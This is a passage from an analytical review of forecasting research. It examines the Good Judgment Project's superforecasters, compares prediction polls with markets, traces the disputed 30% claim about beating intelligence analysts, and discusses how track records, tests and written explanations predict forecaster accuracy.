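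The results for very small groups depend more on effort. If 70% of the members of two teams answer a question, it gets about 17 to 20 elite forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that about 20 elite forecasters could handle 100 questions over nine months if they are this active. The results don't cover an organisation that picks 25 people with excellent records but hears from only a handful of them at a time.

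GJP assigned about 700 people to an LMSR market in Season 3, but the median question attracted only 74 traders. If participation in the sub-elite market was similar in Season 4, the elite market may have had at least as many active traders on a typical question. The claim that a small crowd beat a much larger one is therefore better supported for polls, where the simple average drew on more than 300 sub-elite forecasters.

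A more basic limitation is that the project had removed the ordinary crowd's best members in each of the previous three seasons, and 62% of the people in the crowd had joined for Season 4. The test therefore compared proven forecasters with a crowd of mostly new ones, and did not include a crowd that contained everybody.

With squared errors, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores. So if the project had simply averaged all 569 poll forecasters, and the elite had supplied 24% of the forecasts in proportion to their numbers, the score would have been about 0.213 or better. It might have been much better if the two groups made different mistakes. An average that gave the elite most of the weight and everyone else a little might even have beaten the elite alone. The results show that the elite were more accurate than the other forecasters, but not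 that an organisation should exclude the others.

The newcomers also put the formula at a disadvantage, because it relied mainly on track records and most of the sub-elite crowd had none when the season began. Atanasov says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record of about twenty questions is enough to improve the combined forecast by giving better forecasters more weight. Building that record took time, as did gaining influence in the market by winning, even for good newcomers. A large crowd that kept its members for years could probably narrow the gap, but the Season 4 data don't show by how much.

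The 2% threshold was a practical choice for a tournament with 1,000 to 3,000 forecasters and 100 to 150 questions a season. Atanasov and colleagues could not simulate a looser threshold, because the people just below the cutoff had not worked with the elite. They expect taking the top 5% would do little harm, and that the top 1% may be enough in a pool of more than 2,000 people.

### Why polls no longer beat markets

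The tie between polls and markets appears to contradict the project's earlier work. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in Seasons 2 and 3 in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The project randomly assigned them to a market, individual polls or team polls. In both seasons the market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. In Scientific American, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%.

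The experiment compared ways of using an ordinary crowd. Atanasov explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that none of the participants was a superforecaster.

*research summary prediction polling*, an independent review of this literature, objects that the comparison was uneven because some poll forecasters worked in teams and no traders did, and that play money probably made the market less accurate. Atanasov accepts part of the second point and says that nobody knows how well a market would do with real money and thousands of traders instead of hundreds. He also suggests that markets might struggle because they rely on traders to bet more when they know more than others. Traders often misjudged when to bet heavily, and poll forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than their peers.

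Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the type of market. The 2017 study used a continuous double auction (CDA), while the Season 4 comparison used LMSR markets, which have an automated market maker that is always ready to trade. The project compared the two types in Season 3 by randomly assigning 664 people to a CDA market and 679 to an LMSR market, later increasing each group to 750. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market scored 0.211, 14% better than the CDA market's 0.245. Both markets had similar numbers of traders and about 300 orders per question, so the difference did not come from one market being busier.

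The auction did worst compared with the LMSR on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and the two markets scored about the same on busier questions. The auction also trailed by more when a question was new and had nearly caught up by the time it closed. Both patterns fit Hanson's reason for designing the LMSR. But the link with the number of traders was weak (a correlation of 0.17), and traders chose which questions to trade on, so unpopular questions may have differed in other ways.

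*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) addressed the objection about teams by comparing markets and polls using the same people. In Season 3, 535 traders in a CDA market had to state their own probability for an event before they could place an order on it. They worked alone and all saw the same prices. Any difference between the market price and their combined beliefs therefore had to come from how they expressed their judgements and how the researchers combined them.

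The traders seem to have taken the question seriously, although they weren't rewarded for accurate answers. Only 16% of orders had an expected loss according to the trader's own stated belief, and traders with more accurate beliefs tended to earn more. The table gives Brier scores for 113 yes/no questions, with each step of the formula added to the ones above it.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
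| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| With more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| With extremizing | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and formula | 0.210 |

The market was far better than a simple average of its own traders' beliefs, so, like the formula, it must have responded to new information and given some traders more influence than others. The full formula scored about 7% better than the market (the article says 12%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the formula's improvement over the simple average came in about equal parts from discarding old beliefs and favouring people with good records.

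Averaging the market price with the formula's forecast gave the same score as the formula alone, but improved on the price more consistently. The average beat the price on 85% of the questions, a significant difference. The traders' stated beliefs thus contained information that the price did not fully reflect. Beliefs were most useful in the first half of a question's life, when they scored 0.232 against 0.271 for prices. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues calculated that asking for beliefs only in the first 30 days would have captured about half the benefit.

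Together these experiments make the Season 4 tie less surprising. Ordinary auctions did worse than well-designed polls mainly when trading was thin or the outcome was far off, and the LMSR reduces the problem of thin trading. Good polls and good markets perform similarly enough that the choice between them can depend on other needs. Atanasov and colleagues recommend polls to a manager who is starting from scratch and wants to find accurate people, because forecasters' rankings were more stable across seasons in polls than in markets.

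### Robin Hanson's case for open markets

Hanson, who took part in ACE with a rival team, responded to the 2024 paper in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that restricting a forecasting system to an elite makes sense for a manager with over a thousand participants, many questions, several years, and a trusted subordinate to run the selection. But he is interested in markets as public institutions that could inform law, policy or science, where people distrust each other's motives, and he worries about giving anyone the power to decide who may take part in them.

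Some details of his summary are wrong. He gives the elite advantage as 14% to 18%, but those figures are for the logarithmic score; the Brier scores improved by 20% to 23%. The 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions he describes fit the Season 3 test of the two market types, not the elite comparison. He also lists the benefit of teamwork as a finding, although the paper did not compare people in teams with people working alone. These errors do not affect his argument, which is about institutions.

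Hanson imagines a stock market in which only the top 2% of applicants in a trading contest may speculate. If GJP's result carried over, prices would become more accurate. But skilled speculators now earn most of their profits from less skilled ones, and without those profits they would have less reason to do research. Contestants might also cheat by secretly paying others to make losing trades with them. Above all, the body that certifies the elite could face pressure to favour some groups or protect insiders from competition. He therefore recommends letting as many people as possible trade in public markets, though he would be more willing to restrict a private one.

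The problem of profits did not arise in GJP's elite market, because the LMSR program acted as a subsidy. On a yes/no question that opens at 50%, the most such a program can lose is b × ln 2 × $100, or about $17,300 in play money with b at 250. Informed traders could win up to that amount from the program, even with no weaker traders in the market. A public market could use the same arrangement, as Hanson suggests, but someone would have to fund it with real money. His worry about corruption is harder to assess with GJP's data. The project selected people by a simple numerical rule and had no reason to exclude accurate ones, so its results don't show what would happen if fortunes or laws depended on who was selected.

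An open market may also do some of the selecting by itself. In a working paper reported by the Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung examined 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025 on Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market. They found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. This fits a reply to Hanson from one of his readers, who argued that an organisation needs an open market to find its best traders and can then let them bet more instead of shutting others out. The other 97% of Polymarket traders may still be useful, since their losses may pay the informed minority to take part.

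Yet selecting elite traders still helped in GJP's tournament. Successful traders could also gain influence in the sub-elite market, but the elite market still beat it by 20%. This may be partly because GJP's traders all started each season with the same play money, whereas successful traders on a real-money market can build up funds for years. GJP had also already removed the best traders from the sub-elite market, so the result doesn't show how well an open market does when they can stay.

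Mellers and Tetlock, two of the paper's four authors, founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts and benefits commercially from evidence that elite forecasters are better. This gives others a reason to check the analysis, and they can do so because the project's forecasts are public.

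## What was shown against intelligence analysts and rival teams

The Season 4 test compared GJP's elite forecasters only with the project's own volunteers. Superforecasters became famous through the claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. No known study compared the two groups. The 30% figure comes from a newspaper column. Later writers cited a study for it, but that study compared two whole forecasting systems, which differed in much more than their participants.

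### The origin of the 30% claim

In his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* (1 November 2013), David Ignatius argued that the National Security Agency was collecting more data than anyone could use well, and he cited GJP as evidence that secrets do not guarantee good predictions. He wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He attributed this to "a participant in the project" and did not explain how the difference was measured.

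The claim that the Good Judgment Project (GJP) outperformed intelligence analysts spread quickly. Campbell (2015) quotes an NPR story from April 2014 as saying that the project's predictions were often better than those of analysts with classified information, "according to one report". *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) records Tetlock's own version, a lead of "25 or 30 percent" over the intelligence agencies' internal market. In 2017, an article by Mellers and other project members cited a paper by Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten as finding that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions, but that paper had not tested superforecasters separately.

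### What IARPA's study found

Seth Goldstein, the lead author, was a programme manager at IARPA (and a different Goldstein from the one in the fantasy soccer study). His team compared GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which the intelligence agencies had run on their classified network since 2010. Its traders used points instead of money. The market eventually collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

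The paper remained unpublished, but the research consultancy Arb examined it in a forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). According to the post, the ICPM had a Brier score of 0.23 on 139 questions from Season 3, and GJP's best method scored 0.15, a 34.7% improvement. If the scores use ACE's 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who gave the right answer to every yes/no question a 66% chance would score about 0.23, and one who gave it a 73% chance would score about 0.15.

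GJP's best method took the latest forecasts from a selection of people in its polls, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results, and then extremized the combined forecast. The researchers chose it from about twenty methods after seeing the results, which favours GJP because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. This advantage was probably small, since several other GJP methods scored within 2% of the best one.

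In the same study, GJP's own prediction market did only about as well as the ICPM, and the plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb write that a fair comparison gave GJP a 10% lead, which was not statistically significant. They appear to mean the comparison between the two markets.

A tie between those markets is still remarkable, because GJP's traders had only public information. But IARPA wrote the questions for a public tournament, so it may have left out the subjects on which classified information helps most.

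### The correction

Arb's post originally said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community, repeating part of the error it set out to correct. A reader pointed out that GJP's best method had pooled thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin initially defended the wording by quoting the 2017 article, reasonably assuming that GJP's leaders knew their own data. Arb then asked Good Judgment Inc., which confirmed on 14 March 2022 that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. The post now credits the project's "best-performing aggregation method".

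Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, published a reply that accepted the main point and admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. GJP also had no superforecaster market in Season 3 to compare with the ICPM.

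They also addressed the theory that Ignatius had seen Goldstein's results early. Fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, so he could not have seen the final figures. He might have seen Season 2 results, but they did not know whether he had. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, commented on Arb's post that someone had leaked information about ACE to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied the claim. The origin of the 30% remains uncertain, and its closeness to 34.7% may be a coincidence.

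Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offered an indirect argument in place of the missing comparison. In Season 4, the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between the superforecasters' market and the pooled method that had beaten the ICPM a year earlier, which suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM too. But the argument combines results from two seasons with different questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the market and the pooled method were equally accurate.

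### Explaining the gap

The results from the two markets give only weak support to the idea that GJP led because it had better forecasters. According to technicalities and colleagues, both markets used the LMSR, so they combined people's judgements in much the same way. If GJP's market led by 10%, it scored about 0.21. Only about 0.02 of the total gap of 0.08 would then be between the two groups of traders, and the other 0.06 between GJP's market and its best poll method.

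Arb attributes part of the gap to GJP's formula for combining forecasts, which gave more weight to people who had been right before. The ICPM's price gave more weight to analysts who were willing to bet more. Nobody polled the analysts and combined their forecasts with GJP's formula, but Arb suspects that doing so would have closed much of the gap.

However, the formula's contribution is hard to separate from that of the forecasters. GJP's polls included superforecasters working in teams, and the formula gave them a great deal of weight because of their good records. In Season 4, when neither the sub-elite polls nor the market included superforecasters, the polls were only about 6% ahead in the scores Atanasov and colleagues published. Some of the formula's apparent advantage in Season 3 may therefore have come from the superforecasters.

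The scoring method may also have helped the polls slightly. GJP averaged each poll forecaster's daily scores within a question, which gave forecasters a reason to state probabilities a little above their true beliefs. A question asking whether something will happen by a certain date closes early if it does happen, so a high probability is averaged over only a few days and earns a good score. If the event never happens, the error from the same early forecast is averaged with months of later forecasts. The market traders had no such incentive.

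Thin trading is another possible cause. Even an LMSR market cannot reflect information that no trader brings to it. Ruhl notes that classified markets must restrict who can take part, and Arb describes the ICPM's trading volume as apparently low. This evidence is indirect, however, and GJP's own market also had few traders on a typical question, so a shortage of traders may have made both markets less accurate.

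The ICPM was also a poor test of subject expertise. Intelligence analysts usually specialise, while the tournament's questions ranged across the world. As Ruhl put it, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, so some may have kept to their specialism, and others may have treated the market as a break from it. Without knowing who answered what, nobody can say whether GJP beat experts in their own fields. (Research on health and AI specialists tests that more directly.)

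Two other possible explanations came up in the discussion of Arb's post. GJP paid its volunteers, and people tend to give secret information more weight than equally good public information, which could have made the analysts less accurate. These explanations could all be true, and the study did not vary one factor at a time.

### The market against written reports

The ICPM itself may have been better than the agencies' usual way of making forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested this with 41 intelligence reports from October 2012 to May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of several analysts from different agencies, who were among the most expert on its subject. The researchers posted 99 forecasts from these reports as questions on the ICPM.

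The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts, who did not trade on the market, to estimate the probability that each report implied. They compared these estimates with the market's price on the same day. On average, the market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points, and the estimates drawn from the reports were off by 42.

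Market traders had access to later news, because at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the opening of its questions. Stastny and Lehner found that this could explain only a small part of the difference. When readers adjusted their estimates for events since publication, the average error fell only from 42 points to 39. The market's lead was also largest after short delays and almost vanished after delays of more than 50 days. If later news were responsible, the lead should have grown with the delay.

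In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers' estimates might not represent the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and could easily have confused the two. Mandel calculated Brier scores from the study's data, here on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
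| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 |
| Interpretation adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Before opening the reports, individual readers were about as accurate as the market by Brier score. The market did better on average absolute error (30 points against 37), but that measure rewards exaggeration, so the Brier scores are the better guide. The interpreted reports scored about the same as answering 50% every time.

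The 0.150 in the last row needs more caution because it may be a mistake. Mandel gives its standard deviation as 0.355, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Readers could have produced that spread only by answering nearly every question with a probability close to 0% or 100%, and their earlier forecasts were far less extreme.

Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and their interpretations, and concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts. That conclusion is too strong, because two sets of forecasts about the same events will correlate even if readers interpret every report faithfully. A better test is to compare one reader's own forecasts with another reader's interpretations, because the first reader's opinions cannot have influenced them. Those correlations averaged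 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The readers' opinions seem to have affected their interpretations, but only modestly.

The reports were worded so ambiguously that, on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more. The study therefore shows that the market was more accurate than experienced analysts' interpretations of the reports, but it cannot show what the reports' writers privately believed.

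The market was also not especially accurate on these questions. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Of the 15 events that the market gave a roughly 60% to 80% chance, only four happened. Answering 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the market, although nobody could have known that base rate in advance.

The reports were still useful for more than their forecasts. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes improved accuracy. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and then dropped to 25%. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

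### Why the agencies made little use of the forecasts

The agencies did not adopt that combination. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the ICPM during its existence. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market for a time and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission. Funding ended in 2020. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any finished report that used forecasts from prediction polls.

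Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the obstacles they mentioned into five categories.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain professionally from citing the market, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. The market also gave junior and senior staff an equal say. Some interviewees doubted that the difference between a 20% and a 40% chance would change many important decisions. One interviewee said they had not used the platforms as an analyst because they saw the forecasters as bored people "who did not have an actual job". Many thought this could change if a senior official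 asked to see the forecasts, and 60% supported requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement.

Most interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts or had links to forecasting projects, so the percentages may not represent the agencies as a whole. But Stratman, Patel and Scannell (2023), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, reached a similar view from their experience at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government. They thought the main barriers were cultural. They found that the hardest part of running a crowd forecasting platform was recruiting and keeping participants, especially without firm support from the organisation. They also warned that questions with quick, clear answers are often not the ones decision-makers most need answered.

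### The margin over rival ACE teams

GJP clearly beat the other ACE teams, but the size of its lead is less certain. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler state that GJP was 35% to 72% more accurate than its four academic and industry rivals. Longterm Wiki, which summarises a page from Good Judgment Inc.'s website, attributes the same margin to superforecasters. Kokotajlo gives a range of 30% to 70% over the university teams. These figures all appear to come from people connected with GJP. In the abstract of their 2014 article, Tetlock and colleagues mention only that GJP beat the simple average of the crowd.

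The comparison with other university groups can cover at most the first two seasons. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding those groups after the second year, and GJP continued alone. The first superforecaster teams formed in Season 2, so they cannot have contributed to any lead in Season 1. Each group's result also depended on its own volunteers, training and formulas, so a margin between groups measures the whole system, as does the 34.7% lead over the ICPM.

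The meaning of "72% more accurate" is also unclear. The ICPM figure is a reduction in the Brier score. If the 72% is also a reduction, and GJP scored 0.15 as it did against the ICPM, the weakest rival would have scored about 0.54, worse than answering 50% to every yes/no question. If the rival's score was instead 72% higher than GJP's, it would have been about 0.26, which is much more plausible. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not give the scores needed to tell which is meant.

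GJP's lead over IARPA's control group is easier to interpret because IARPA had set targets for it in advance. Kokotajlo records improvements of 60% and 78% in the first two years, when IARPA required 20% and 35%. These results are strong evidence that GJP's combination of methods worked, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the small elite teams.

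## Selecting people by track record

A team of last season's best forecasters is useful only to the extent that its members keep doing well. Some of them ranked high because of skill, but others were lucky on a few close calls and may not be lucky again. If a thousand equally skilled people entered a tournament, twenty would still finish in the top 2%, and a year later those twenty would do no better on average than everyone else.

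### How much of a ranking lasts

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from a standard model in psychology:

X = T + E

X is a person's measured score, T is their lasting skill, and E is everything else, including luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. Nobody can observe T directly, but researchers can measure the same people twice. If skill stays the same and luck in one season is unrelated to luck in the next, the correlation between the two sets of scores, called the test-retest reliability, equals the reliability. It is 0 if one season's ranking doesn't help predict the next season's and 1 if the ranking repeats exactly.

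Atanasov and colleagues calculated it for GJP's sub-elite forecasters, using each person's percentile rank, by Brier score or earnings, within their condition.

| Seasons compared | Polls | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.37 (412 people) | 0.25 (237 people) |
| 3 and 4 | 0.44 (244 people) | 0.18 (508 people) |
| Both pairs, each person counted once | 0.38 (549 people) | 0.20 (591 people) |

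Earnings are probably less stable because a single large bet can decide whether a trader has a good or bad season, whereas a poll forecaster's penalty on any one question is at most 2 points before averaging.

The correlation can be used to predict how the winners will do. In a normal distribution, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation, 0.38, implies that the group's average member should be about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in the next season, ahead of roughly 82% of forecasters instead of 98%. For the markets, the same calculation gives about 0.5, ahead of 69%. This drop is regression to the mean. It occurs because the good luck that helped them into the top 2% will not, on average, repeat, and it does not imply that anyone has become worse.

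The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, similar working conditions in both seasons, and a relationship that is as strong at the top of the ranking as in the middle. It also treats a correlation between ranks as a correlation between scores, which makes the prediction slightly too low.

The figure is also likely to be low because Atanasov and colleagues left out everyone who became a superforecaster, changed systems or dropped out. Removing the best people narrows the range of skill, which weakens a correlation. But the effect is small, since removing the top 2% of a normal distribution would lower a correlation of 0.40 to 0.38. Correcting for both the ranks and the missing superforecasters raises the prediction from 0.9 to about 1.0 standard deviations. A similar correction for the people who dropped out would require knowing how they would have done.

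A direct comparison found no evidence that a market is a worse place to look for talent than a poll, although this arithmetic implies that it should be. In Season 3 all the superforecasters worked in team polls, whichever system they had come from. Those newly promoted from individual polls had an average Brier score of 0.196. Those from team polls scored 0.003 better and those from markets 0.005 better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only about 20 of them were former traders, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

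### Why superforecasters did not seem to fall back

The most famous results suggest much less regression. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, contrary to the expected regression to the mean, two years in a row. *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives a correlation of about 0.65 between individuals' results in one year and the next, and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Kokotajlo repeats the 70% figure but notes some regression.

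The 0.65 and the 70% are hard to reconcile. The table shows what different correlations would imply for the top 2% if scores were normally distributed and nothing else changed.

| Correlation between seasons | Average position next season (standard deviations above the mean) | Share still in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.38 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.65 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 70% |

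Even a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about a quarter of superforecasters in the top 2%. The 70% figure may be higher partly because of what counted as keeping one's status. Under the project's rules, people who had qualified stayed in the elite unless they dropped out or asked to leave. If the 70% means people who stayed, it is weak evidence of accuracy. If it means people who finished in the top 2% again, something besides skill must have kept them there.

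Promotion to an elite team may itself have improved the superforecasters' performance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask teammates questions. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' performance to cognitive ability and style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a richer working environment, all of which reinforced each other. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

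The new conditions would have had to lift the group by about 1.5 standard deviations to cancel all the regression to the mean if the correlation under unchanged conditions was 0.38, or by about 0.85 if it was 0.65. The project invited everyone who qualified, so the lift can't be measured against similar forecasters who stayed in ordinary conditions. In Season 3, returning superforecasters scored 0.025 better than those newly promoted from individual polls, perhaps because a season in the elite had improved them, or perhaps because they had shown their skill for longer and the less committed had left.

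The correlations also differ because researchers measured different things. When Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves of about 22, the correlation between the halves was 0.74, against roughly 0.45 between seasons. Both halves come from the same months, so how closely someone followed the news and how busy they were will affect their accuracy in both. A year later, their job, interest or free time may have changed. A correlation for all forecasters, superforecasters included, would also be higher than one for the sub-elite, because it covers a wider range of skill and because promotion to superforecaster would help the leaders stay ahead.

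An organisation choosing people for work over the next year should therefore expect a correlation closer to the one between seasons than to 0.74, which measures how well a record predicts performance on similar questions at about the same time.

### What predicts accuracy before a record exists

A new tournament has no past scores, which Himmelstein and colleagues call the cold-start problem. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked for early signs of skill among 743 GJP volunteers who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. They left out the superforecasters, but including them did not change the results.

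The volunteers took tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. Higher scores on the reasoning and political knowledge tests each had a correlation of 0.22 with better accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, had a correlation of only 0.10. On a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the volunteers averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such tests might separate people better in a more mixed population.

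Reasoning ability also predicted accuracy less well over time. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice helped lower scorers catch up.

People's behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than any test did. Mellers and colleagues combined the measures of each kind and calculated how closely each combination was related to accuracy.

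| Information about the forecaster | Multiple correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test results | 0.31 |
| Training and teamwork | 0.34 |
| Frequency of updating and time spent on questions | 0.54 |
| All of these | 0.64 |

A multiple correlation works like an ordinary one but uses several measures at once. These figures are somewhat higher than they would be for new people, because the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same data.

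Frequent updating was the best single sign of an accurate forecaster, with a correlation of 0.49. But its effect disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question. Updating seems to have improved accuracy mainly by letting people use later news, so it may not identify people whose first judgement is better. Update frequency would therefore be much less useful for choosing people who will answer each question once.

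Atanasov and Himmelstein later compared many predictors of accuracy among 515 GJP forecasters who worked alone. Each measure in the table comes from half of a person's questions or from a test, and accuracy comes from questions not used to calculate that measure. A positive number means that the measure is associated with better accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
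| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Small changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Frequent updating | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Self-rated expertise was one of the most reliable measures in the study, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two halves of the questions. People who considered themselves experts on one half also did so on the other, but their self-ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. High reliability shows that a measure captures something stable, but not necessarily skill.

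Tetlock's 2005 study of experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea. Among the Good Judgment Project forecasters, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Proxy scores, in the second row of the table, rate forecasters before any outcomes are known. They replace the outcome in the Brier formula with the crowd's current forecast. If the crowd says 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the proxy score on the 0-to-2 scale is 2 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.02. The method works because the crowd is usually more accurate than its members. Researchers compared pairs of forecasters using proxy scores from 30 questions. About 65% of the time, the one with the better score was more accurate on other questions.

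Proxy scores penalise people who are right when the crowd is wrong, the same people whom Budescu and Chen's contribution scores reward. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that in one study proxy scores were slightly better at spotting poor forecasters than outstanding ones. Their statistical model gave most weight to people who stayed near the crowd but made confident first forecasts, and who then updated often.

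### Short tests and written explanations

A proficiency test can be short if its questions resemble the task. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which tests whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Scores on the 18-question version had a correlation of 0.50 with forecasting accuracy, and scores on the 9-question version had a correlation of 0.39. Both are higher than the usual results for reasoning tests, but the study measured accuracy on only 11 events. Another test included questions with no correct answer and recorded how often people skipped them, which had a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy.

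A longer test may predict forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a shorter one. Himmelstein and colleagues first gave volunteers 106 questions on reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, which took 51 minutes on average. The results, combined with demographic details such as education, explained 14% of the differences in people's accuracy. A year later, they gave a different group 36 questions, and the results explained 11%.

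A newer approach looks at forecasters' written reasons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model (GPT-4o in most of the tests) to check 55,463 explanations from GJP's forecasters for sixty patterns of reasoning. They expected some patterns, such as using past data to work out a base rate, to accompany good forecasts, and others, such as reducing a complicated situation to a single cause, to accompany bad ones. A statistical model then combined the sixty ratings into one score.

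The score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. For older methods of text analysis, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. The season figures are higher because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. The researchers also applied the score to a separate set of forecasts made after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have relied on remembered outcomes. The correlations there were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

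The explanation was more useful than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous year for judging a single forecast, but the previous year's accuracy was still better for judging the forecaster. The score was better at identifying people likely to do badly than at finding the very best, so it suits a first round of screening more than choosing a small elite.

Human ratings of the quality of the same GJP explanations predicted forecast accuracy less well than the language model's score did, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.23. The raters seem to have favored longer explanations. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but forecasts with longer explanations were not more accurate.

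### How quickly past scores take over

Himmelstein and colleagues studied how track records take over from tests as predictors of accuracy, using data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017 to combine human forecasts with computer models. The organisers assigned forecasters to research teams at random. The first season had 188 questions, and the analysis covered 326 volunteers. The second had 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. As questions closed, the researchers recalculated each person's record and used it, along with test results and demographic details, to predict accuracy on later questions.

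In both seasons, past performance became the best source of information for selecting people once 20 questions had closed. Past performance included how active people had been as well as how accurate. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better guide than their accuracy until more than 40 questions had closed. Accuracy was the better guide from the start among the paid workers, probably because the payment rules made them all about equally active.

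Participants did not all answer every question. By the time twenty questions had closed, the average volunteer in the analysis had made 36 forecasts, including repeated forecasts on the same question, and the average paid worker had made nine.

The researchers also tested whether a more sophisticated record would help. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, takes account of the fact that some questions reveal more about ability than others. In a common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

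P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

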